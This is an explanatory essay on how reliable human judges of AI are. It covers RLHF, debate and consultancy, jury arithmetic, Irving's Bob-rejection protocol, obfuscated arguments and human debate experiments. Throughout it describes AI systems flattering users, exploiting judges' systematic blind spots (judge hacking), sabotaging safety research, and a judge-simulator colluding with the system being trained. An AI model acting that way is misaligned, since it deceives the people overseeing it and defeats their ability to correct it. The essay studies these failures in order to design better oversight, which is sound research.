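# How reliable human judges of AI are, and whether the question has been neglected or answered

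## What the question about human judges asks

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge which outputs are good. In AI safety research, a human judge is a person who evaluates an output, or an argument about it, so that developers can train or check the system. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) sets out a research programme on how reliable these judgments are. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe assume that a person with the right help can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and Askell considered this an open question that only experiments with people could settle.

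This training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works roughly as follows. People compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model that predicts those picks, then adjust the AI system until its outputs score well with the predictor. Truth affects the training only through the judges' picks. A system trained this way might have, in Irving and Askell's words, "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best".

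A judge's mistakes do less harm if they cancel out. Random errors average out as verdicts accumulate, but systematic errors, which judges share and repeat, do not. Training a system on more verdicts from the same sort of judge only reinforces them. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that systems that learn from human ratings are often sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

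Irving and Askell had several reasons to expect wrong verdicts. People are biased and lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some tasks, such as designing the best transit system, need more computation than a person can manage. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds the everyday example of a judge who may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about AI agents doing the safety research itself. They argue that people would then have to assess work on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and could approve a badly misleading safety assessment even if no AI agent had tried to sabotage it.

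### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check well unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also call it amplified oversight. The overseer has far fewer resources than the system, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method must stay reliable even when overseers cannot reproduce the reasoning they are assessing. The usual strategy is to reduce a hard question to easier ones that a person can judge.

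Irving and Askell chose to examine debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed a year earlier in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and Askell give the example of a traveller choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the traveller, who knows little about either place, is the judge. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bali's advocate replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Alaska's advocate has nothing to add, so Bali wins. The traveller didn't have to think of the passport problem, only to follow the exchange, and the debaters didn't have to discuss cost, jet lag and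 the weather. If Alaska's advocate is good at predicting which objections will succeed, the failure of the one it chose is evidence that the others would have failed too.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the adviser. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In a consultancy about the holiday, the adviser for Bali could talk about beaches, and the passport would come up only if the traveller thought to ask.

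*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy of sorts, so the baseline is closer to ordinary use than it may sound. Outside the laboratory, though, the system normally picks its own answer, and it may be right much more than half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Confirmation bias*. Deferring to the system is then a reasonable strategy, and any form of oversight has to do better.

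### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell hypothesized that the best play in a debate, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, yields true and useful answers. Whether it does depends on the judge. If the judge is biased but willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias, an honest debater will expose it, and the verdict will be better than the judge could have reached alone. Debate also improves the verdict of a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But if the judge gladly accepts whatever flatters a prejudice and won't listen to reasons why the evidence is bad, the winning strategy is to appeal to the prejudice, and training will produce debaters who do so.

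On this view, debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, which suggests that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above it.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite when discussing groups of judges, has a sharp threshold at exactly one half. Suppose 101 judges err independently and vote by majority on a two-answer question. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell derive no such result for debate, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the threshold model "is only intuition". They add that the region in between could be very large, or that the threshold could vary so much by question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If the threshold does vary by question,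 there is no single answer to whether people are good enough judges, and an experiment on reading comprehension may reveal little about judging computer code.

They broke the problem into seven questions, framed for debate but mostly applicable to any method that learns from people:

1. How skilled are people as judges by default? A random person with no training might fall for fallacious reasoning, and the AI system would then learn to use it.
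2. Is there a way to tell good judges from bad ones? Experimenters could compare a judge's verdicts with those of experts, of other judges, or of people with more time. Ideally the filter would need no answer key, though testing the filter takes one.
3. Does the ability to judge transfer across domains? If it doesn't, success on questions with known answers gives little reason for trust on the rest.
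4. Can training make people better judges? The precedent is forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who outpredicted many professionals for years, and brief training in probability still helped forecasters one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.
5. Which questions do people answer well? Wording may matter here, since stating a problem in frequencies can reduce known biases.
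6. Would restrictions on the debate make it easier to judge? A rule that debaters stick to calm, factual statements might help, though Irving and Askell allow that the opposite could turn out to be true.
7. Do people judge better in groups, and if so, should they vote, talk the case through, or review one another's verdicts?

In February 2019, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* advertised for social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Both authors later left OpenAI, Irving for DeepMind, according to the forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*.

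### Judging debaters who argue to win

All seven questions are hard because the judge has to do well against debaters who argue as well as possible. In an experiment with random debaters, honesty might win merely because none of them had practised lying. So the experimenter must train debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the winners before measuring the judges. A new task may require repeating this process. Even then, there might be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has found. The experiment must also meet the ordinary requirements of a fair test, such as plausible false answers and facts that the judge can check.

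Irving and Askell ran into this difficulty themselves. In one prototype, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and debated which it was, while the judge could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge at the end. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller patches of the image. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because human liars struggle to invent details that quickly. There is no reason to think a machine would have the same trouble.

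Irving and Askell also tried informal debates between experts. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. The two debates were on different questions, so the comparison shows only that format might matter a lot. Irving and Askell offered the second transcript as an illustration and warned readers not to treat it as data.

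They proposed human debaters because no AI system of 2019 could hold a real debate in natural language. AI systems now can. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed human judges debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The demand for the best possible debaters is still unmet, however, because these copies were following instructions to argue an assigned side and had not been trained on the judges' verdicts.

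Much of the confusion about what experiments have established comes from running together three different claims:

- Unaided accuracy: people who see a question and the candidate answers, with no help, usually pick the right one.
- Assisted accuracy: people are right more often with some form of help, such as a debate, than without it.
- Accuracy under optimisation: people go on being right after developers have trained a system to win them over.

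None of these guarantees the others. Debate doesn't need unaided accuracy, since its purpose is to get good verdicts from people who would do badly alone. Assisted accuracy is a comparison between judging with and without help, so judges can improve and still do poorly. Help that lifts them from 45% to 60% on two-way questions still leaves them wrong two times in five.

Safety depends on the judge's accuracy under optimisation, and good results in an ordinary experiment can mislead about this. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one false answer in a hundred. This is an excellent judge for a system that takes no account of the judge. But training rewards whatever the judge approves, so the system drifts towards the false answers that this judge wrongly approves. The judge's error rate on the system's new answers can rise far above 1%, even though the judge has not changed. Researchers call it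 judge hacking when a system wins approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes the form this can take in debate, where debaters steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

Debate also creates pressure in the other direction, because training rewards the opponent for exposing the trick. The threshold question is again which pressure is stronger for a real human judge, and an experiment with untrained debaters cannot settle it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that, because their debaters argued fixed statements, their results concern average-case robustness, not the worst case that an adversary could reach.

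### What would count as answered, and as neglected

A full answer would specify a kind of question and a kind of judge, and show whether the honest side wins against debaters trained hard to beat that judge. It would also give some reason to expect the same result on questions for which nobody has an answer key, since the methods are meant for those questions. Evidence on judges' accuracy, unaided or assisted, can settle parts of the list of seven, such as whether training helps people judge, without providing this full answer.

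Irving and Askell were willing to accept a partial answer. A dependable ranking of debate formats would be useful even if nobody could say how good the best one is in absolute terms. A list of the topics that people judge badly would also be useful, since developers could then train systems to decline those topics. A clear negative result would count as an answer too. They thought it might be easier to believe than a positive one, because alignment gets harder as systems get more capable, so judges who fail against weak debaters are unlikely to do well against strong ones.

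A question is neglected if more people and money could usefully go to it than do now, so a question can stay open for years without being neglected. Whether this one is neglected depends heavily on which research counts as work on it. Recchia and colleagues note that researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, very widely in human-computer interaction but hardly at all in scalable oversight. The field therefore looks busy if one counts the broader literature, and much less so if one counts only experiments on accuracy under optimisation.

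It also matters what is missing. In the forum post on careers for social scientists, a computational cognitive scientist who fitted OpenAI's 2019 job description guessed that there were between zero and two such openings a year and called them very competitive. If that was right, there was a shortage of jobs, not candidates. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, still describes the cognitive and social properties of human judgements as "strikingly under-examined". They are calling for a research programme they designed, so their claim alone cannot establish neglect. A count of the studies that use people as judges, and of the jobs and grants that support those studies, would be better evidence.

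## What the theory requires of a human judge

Theorists study debate using computational complexity, which classifies problems by how much time and memory it takes to solve them. In their models, the judge can do only a modest amount of checking, and the debaters are far more powerful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

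The judge in that result never makes a mistake. That assumption is fair for a machine that checks logic but strong for a person, and some later theorists have tried to weaken it.

### How little the judge has to check

Human time is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that it can be very little. They use a technique called cross-examination, which works roughly as follows:

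1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a long computation. Alice writes down the output of every step, ending in the answer she is defending.
2. Bob either accepts all of it or points to one step whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which step Bob chose, looks up its output and its two inputs, and checks that step alone. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

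Naming one step out of a million takes 20 binary digits, and the output and inputs take three more, so the judge makes 23 queries, one per digit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That estimate is a little low, because the number of queries depends on the length of the computation, which can be much longer than the input. But the number grows only with the logarithm of that length, so a computation of a trillion steps would need only about 43 queries.

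The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for realistic debaters and whether debates between actual language models behave this way. They also don't know how the number of queries changes when the judge has to consult people about values.

A human judge's consistent mistakes create a further problem, because the judge uses nearly all the queries to read which step Bob chose and then checks only that step. If the judge always accepts one kind of false step, Alice can put her error in a step of that kind, and Bob will lose even though he finds it and points to it. If the judge always rejects one kind of correct step, a dishonest Bob can win by pointing to one. This is true even if the judge would have checked the other 999,999 steps correctly.

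### Random errors, systematic errors and juries

A majority vote among a few judges removes most random errors, but not systematic ones. If people get each check right 95% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote of five cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

Groups of judges with the same average accuracy can make different kinds of error. Suppose 101 independent judges vote on two-answer questions, and each is right 62% of the time on every question. The majority is then right about 99% of the time. Now suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The average is still 62%, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. It gets nearly all of the first set right and nearly all of the second set wrong, and adding judges would not change this. The judges still decide independently, but they tend to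 get the same questions wrong.

Even the jury's 80% accuracy holds only while the questions arrive in those proportions, and a system trained to win will steer disputes toward the remaining fifth. On those questions the majority is almost always wrong, while a single judge is right 30% of the time. Once they make up more than half of the disputes, the jury does worse than one judge picked at random. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same thing when AI agents do safety research, with mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) documents this kind of exploitation in systems trained against an AI judge.

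A jury can still help if different questions mislead different members. Suppose 99 judges are of three kinds, 33 of each, and each kind is misled by a different fifth of the questions, with no overlap. On a question that misleads one kind, each judge of the other two kinds is still right 70% of the time, and the majority is right about 93% of the time. With only two kinds in equal numbers, the majority would be right about half the time on such a question.

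*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, makes the theoretical case for juries. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries may reduce the risk. It adds that a larger panel doesn't help when jurors share a bias, which is consistent with the calculation above.

How much juries help therefore depends on how far people's blind spots overlap, and we can't determine that mathematically. Some fallacies may fool nearly everyone, and trained debaters would have good reason to look for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to measure performance on the worst claims an adversary can reach. They leave open whether to weight votes by confidence, how to make a jury diverse, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Carro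 and colleagues have begun to study these questions. Among the panels they tried with people, weighting votes by confidence worked best.

### Changing the protocol instead of the people

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead leaves the human judges as they are and changes the rules of the debate so that their mistakes can't let a false claim win.

Irving starts from an ideal procedure, M, that would work through a whole tree of arguments and consult a person at the end of each branch. Running M would take far too much work, and debate is a shortcut to the answer it would give. Irving calls these people H. H's answer to a question is partly random, since people don't always answer the same way.

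The usual assumption is that M, consulting H, would give a safe answer. If people's errors are random, M can ask often enough to average them out. If the errors are systematic, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions, ones that people get right. Irving considers this a lot to ask, and he proposes a weaker assumption, which he labels G:

- H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ.

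Nobody has to know which questions those are. Irving then adds a rule called Bob rejection to a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions under μ as rejected. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes.

If people are wrong on no more than that fraction, Bob can mark every question they get wrong and correct the answer, so Alice gains nothing from their mistakes. Irving states that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim survives errors on an ε-fraction of questions. A claim that depends on one human judgement will usually fail because Bob can reject that judgement, but a claim with several separate lines of support may survive if rejecting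 them all would exceed Bob's allowance.

The weak point, which Irving discusses at length, is the choice of μ. One candidate is the natural distribution, the questions that people normally receive. But trained debaters may lead the judge to very strange questions. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, and the debaters learn to steer so that 60% of the questions at the ends of branches come from that 1%. Assumption G is still true, but the judges are wrong 60% of the time. Bob's power to reject answers guards against this, but if the whole debate has moved into a small part of the natural distribution, Bob can reject everything in it, and Alice can't win even when she is right.

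The other candidate is the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Developers can observe it by running the debaters. But the claim that human judges rarely err on these questions is much stronger, and further training changes the questions.

A classifier that covers every possible question is also far too large for Bob to write down. Irving works around this by freezing a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, who decides whether to reject each question. The protocol resets Cliff after each question to keep him consistent, and tests him on questions sampled from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving would like to build Cliff up gradually during the debate but doesn't know how, because different branches may need answers to overlapping questions. He is also unsure how much of the result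 would hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

#### Is the new assumption easier to establish?

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions that matter have no answer key. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time can give better answers, which helps estimate ε if one knows μ, though μ is hard to know. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a bit. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds roughly the highest ε at which the system still makes progress, but people's real error rate might be higher.

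Wei Dai also gave an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. In it, an oracle that correctly answers whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the people, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, and Bob can reject them all, so Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this. The problem seems most worrying for specialised questions, where only a few human judgements are relevant.

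Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, observed that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Assumption G does not obviously account for this. One could count each wording and each state of the judge as a separate question, but that makes μ even harder to specify.

G is logically weaker than the premise that people judge well wherever the debate leads. It is also easier to test in one respect, because the experimenter has to count errors but doesn't have to predict where they will occur. If people answered 300 questions drawn at random from μ without a mistake, the experimenter could be 95% confident that their error rate was below 1%. But the test needs the right μ and an answer key, and both are usually missing for the questions that debate is meant for. The protocol also requires true claims to have arguments that survive the loss of some human answers,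 which depends on the subject as well as on the judges. Irving has made the premise precise enough to test in some domains, but where there is no answer key, G is about as hard to establish as the premise it replaces.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments that simulated debate with human debaters and a judge, to find a way for non-experts to get helpful answers from experts. The experiments revealed what researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time.

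The problem affects recursive debate, in which the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one, split it again, and continue until they reach a statement that a person can judge. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that something must be wrong but can't tell which subclaim is false, and a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. If the false subclaim is split into ten more, and this continues for five levels, there are 100,000 endpoints. If only one is false, an honest debater who guesses at every level has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching it. At every other endpoint, the judge correctly rules that the statement is true, and the dishonest debater wins.

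The honest debater gains nothing by saying that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater faced with a sound argument could say the same thing, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart. In Irving and Askell's holiday example, the failure of the passport objection was informative because Alaska's advocate could be expected to choose the strongest objection available. The judge can't make that inference when nobody can find the strongest objection.

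In its May 2025 agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the dishonest side can build such an argument in polynomial time, while the honest side might need exponential time to refute it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on a complexity model of debate that accounts for how much computation the debaters need, shows that natural attempts at recursive debate have the same problem. Any fix has to come from the rules of the debate, because better judges would not solve the problem.

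### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes such a fix. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and does well if she can show that Bob's estimate for it was inaccurate.

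In the example with ten subclaims, Bob can give each one a probability of 90%, which registers his doubt even though he doesn't know which one is false. If Alice doesn't know either, she can't pick out the wrong estimate, so the obfuscation doesn't help her. The goal is for honest play to take about as much computing power as dishonest play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines a safety argument based on this protocol, requires that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice.

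It is less obvious how to combine the estimates. If each of the ten subclaims had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 35%. If Bob knew that exactly one was false, but not which one, 90% would still be the correct estimate for each, but the argument would be certain to fail. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues warn that existing oversight protocols, including debate, lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

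The protocol also assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. When this assumption fails, the protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues consider this safe, but it makes the protocol less useful. UK AISI expects that most real computations will have at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater might start by elaborating the question, and if the elaboration is wrong, everything built on it is wrong too.

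People still have to judge whether the final subclaim at the end of a branch is true, and they see only that subclaim. Buhl and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could therefore define a term differently from one subclaim to the next. Each subclaim might look fine to its judge even though the argument as a whole is invalid. Cross-examination can catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate can't.

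UK AISI's agenda listed testing the protocol with human participants or current AI systems as an open problem. Researchers have since trained language models to play both roles on questions with known answers, but there appears to be no published trial with human judges. In their October 2026 review of the field, Carro and colleagues still mention the protocol among the theoretical proposals.

### What the debate safety case asks of people

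A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that debate training could keep the agent's error rate below some bound, and that the setting could tolerate the errors that remain. They don't think anyone can make the argument convincingly yet.

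Their argument doesn't involve people judging every debate, because training would need far too many verdicts. A model that simulates human judges would give most of them. Buhl and colleagues therefore need to bound two systematic errors:

- the error of the human judgements, compared with the truth
- the error of the simulation, compared with the human judgements

They expect random errors to average out during training. They would use trial debates to establish the first bound, but they raise several objections themselves. In mathematics, verdicts can be compared with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers. In those fields, checking for known biases can miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the systematic error would need to be.

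The second bound could fail if the simulator deliberately misrepresented human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues think developers could rule this out by showing that the simulator isn't capable of it, since the simulator doesn't have to be superhuman.

They limit the case to questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, where they expect more emotional and moral bias. Even so, they predict that good human input will be among the hardest parts to secure. They are tentatively optimistic that better tools, a better choice of judges, and rules that let debaters block certain kinds of claims could improve this input. Blocking rules of this kind would be a version of Irving's proposal, so the safety case has the same difficulty of estimating ε.

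### What experiments with people still have to measure

The theory requires error rates for individual questions, especially those that trained debaters choose. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish the two groups of judges in the jury calculation. An experiment with twenty judges on every question could, because the first group would have about 12 right answers out of 20 on each question, while the second would have about 14 on most questions and about 6 on the bad fifth.

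Experimenters would then have to repeat the measurement as the debaters train against those judges, because the rise in errors during training distinguishes the induced distribution from the natural one. Collecting the same data from several kinds of judges would show how much their blind spots overlap and whether a diverse jury is worth using. Giving some judges more time or expertise would help estimate ε, as Irving hopes, but would miss any error that those judges share with the rest.

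Two further measurements concern how a protocol uses the verdicts. One is how closely a simulated judge agrees with real people on the questions debaters find after training against the simulation, where a small disagreement could matter a great deal. The other is stability, which UK AISI wants researchers to test by making small changes to a debate's inputs, with both human and AI subjects, and seeing how often the conclusion changes. If the conclusion changes often, prover-estimator debate will decline to answer many of the questions people need help with, however good the judges are.

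## Experiments in which the judge cannot see what the debaters see

Experimenters can measure how often judges err only on questions where they know the answer and the judges don't. They also need debaters who lie well. Irving and Askell set out what else a fair test of debate requires:

- The experimenter knows the true answer.
- A false answer is plausible, so that honesty doesn't win automatically.
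- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A full proof of the answer is too long to fit into the debate. Otherwise one side could write it out and ignore the other.
- The judge can check some facts. A coin flip that only the debaters have seen fails this test, because the judge has nothing to go on.
- The debaters have no "tells", such as a tone of voice or a long pause, that would give away a human liar but not a machine.
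- There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistics.

They also hoped for realistic tasks, and for tasks that trigger known biases, but they were willing to start without either.

These conditions are difficult to satisfy together. If the right answer is beyond dispute, the wrong one often looks silly. Experts know more than a lay judge, but most have never practised arguing for a false answer in their subject. Irving and Askell limited contact between the judge and the debaters to reduce tells, and as a result the misunderstanding in their first computer science debate went unnoticed. Each further condition also leaves fewer usable questions and fewer people who can debate them.

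### What hiding a text achieves

A hidden-text experiment avoids several of these problems by having the debaters read a long story that the judge doesn't read. Anyone who has read the story knows more than the judge, so experimenters can recruit debaters who argue well without needing rare expertise. The story is too long to quote in full, and because it is fiction, the judge can't know the answer from elsewhere. If software marks the verbatim quotations, the judge also has some facts that neither side can fake.

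The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. When the dataset was built, some people answered the questions after only 45 seconds with the text, while others had as long as they liked. Questions that hurried readers get wrong but careful readers get right have a known answer and a tempting wrong one.

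One of these questions is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The honest side points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but the opponent could quote any passage that did mention them, so the opponent's failure to do so is evidence that there isn't one.

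The design is unrealistic because few people need an AI system's help with science fiction. It also doesn't guarantee that the debaters lie well.

### OpenAI's debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano ran their experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They tried hidden-text questions but settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, because they wanted judges to face unfamiliar and confusing concepts. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

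The researchers began with free-form debates in which each statement could be up to 350 characters long. They planned to collect verdicts from large numbers of paid online workers and compare them with the verdicts of people who had seen only a single explanation, right or wrong. They dropped the plan when they found that the debates didn't work reliably even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

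The dishonest debater had several ways to avoid being caught. One was to pretend not to understand a question and ask a new one. Another was to be the first to propose a misleading breakdown of the problem, then fill it in with statements that were individually true. Barnes and Christiano responded with stricter rules, under which the debaters divide an argument into claims and the debate narrows to one of them. These rules exposed a problem with ambiguity. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone in one step and the ice plus the air in another.

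Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent, one that doesn't know how the debate has gone since, and show the judge any inconsistency. People can't be copied, so when an answer surprised the other side, the human debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and Christiano thought this helped.

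Judges in these experiments were meant to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and everyone taking part was meant to feel that dishonest debaters were at a fundamental disadvantage. Free-form debate fell short of this standard, and debate under structured rules ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments, which later led to prover-estimator debate. The findings are mostly qualitative, so they are hard to compare with those of later experiments.

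### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The next experimenters returned to stories, but hid them only partly from the judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong.

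The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story throughout. In the first condition they had only the story. The second added the quotations from both sides, and the third added the arguments as well.

Quotations from the story improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. In about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that hurried readers had often picked and careful readers had considered the best decoy. Accuracy on those questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Accuracy on the remaining questions followed the same order. Longer time limits made almost no difference in a pilot, so lack of time was probably not the only reason the arguments didn't help.

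A trained debater could exploit some of the judges' habits. Judges chose an answer about four percentage points more often for each additional quotation supporting it. They also slightly favoured longer arguments. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither side answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. This time the team hired 32 freelancers as judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, again with the story available.

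Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when opening arguments were added and 72.2% when rebuttals were added too. Judges could also abstain, and the share of wrong answers rose from about 17% without arguments to 20–21% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses so that guessing paid only for judges who were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was 13–14% with or without arguments.

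Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit or a small harm. Poor writing seems unlikely to explain the result. The researchers checked a sample, gave the arguments and rebuttals average scores above 7 out of 10, and found that at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the other side.

### The first clear benefit

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges. They recruited 19 people at New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team. All 19 both debated and judged, though never in the same session.

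Each debate started with the judge estimating how likely each answer was. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns, and the judge could ask questions, update the estimate and decide when to stop. Debaters could write at most 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Liars tended to take longer to write, so the judge saw the debaters' latest statements only after both had submitted them.

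Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. The highest achievable score was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, and judges in debates saw only 3.5% of the story.

Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference in accuracy, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 percentage points. The calculation treats the sessions as independent, which they acknowledge isn't strictly true, because the same few people judged many sessions and some questions shared a story. Debates also began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, when both the judges and the people arguing for wrong answers had more practice. The interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

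#### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after changing sides, so nobody could reply to the reasoning behind the verdict. The main problem in consultancy, present in 52% of the mistaken sessions, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

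Michael and colleagues take this as a reason to expect debate to improve with better debaters and consultancy to get worse. This seems plausible, but the percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format. Better training would also improve the dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily.

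The judges' confidence is less encouraging than their accuracy. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who gave the right answer a 50% probability and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, only slightly better than that, and −1.24 in consultancies, which was worse. Someone who took part in the debates and always claimed 84% confidence would have scored roughly −0.7. The real judges lost points by being confidently wrong. When they claimed to be at least 95% sure in a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

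### Language models as debaters

The same judges also evaluated GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as a debater and as a consultant. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was a repeat. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

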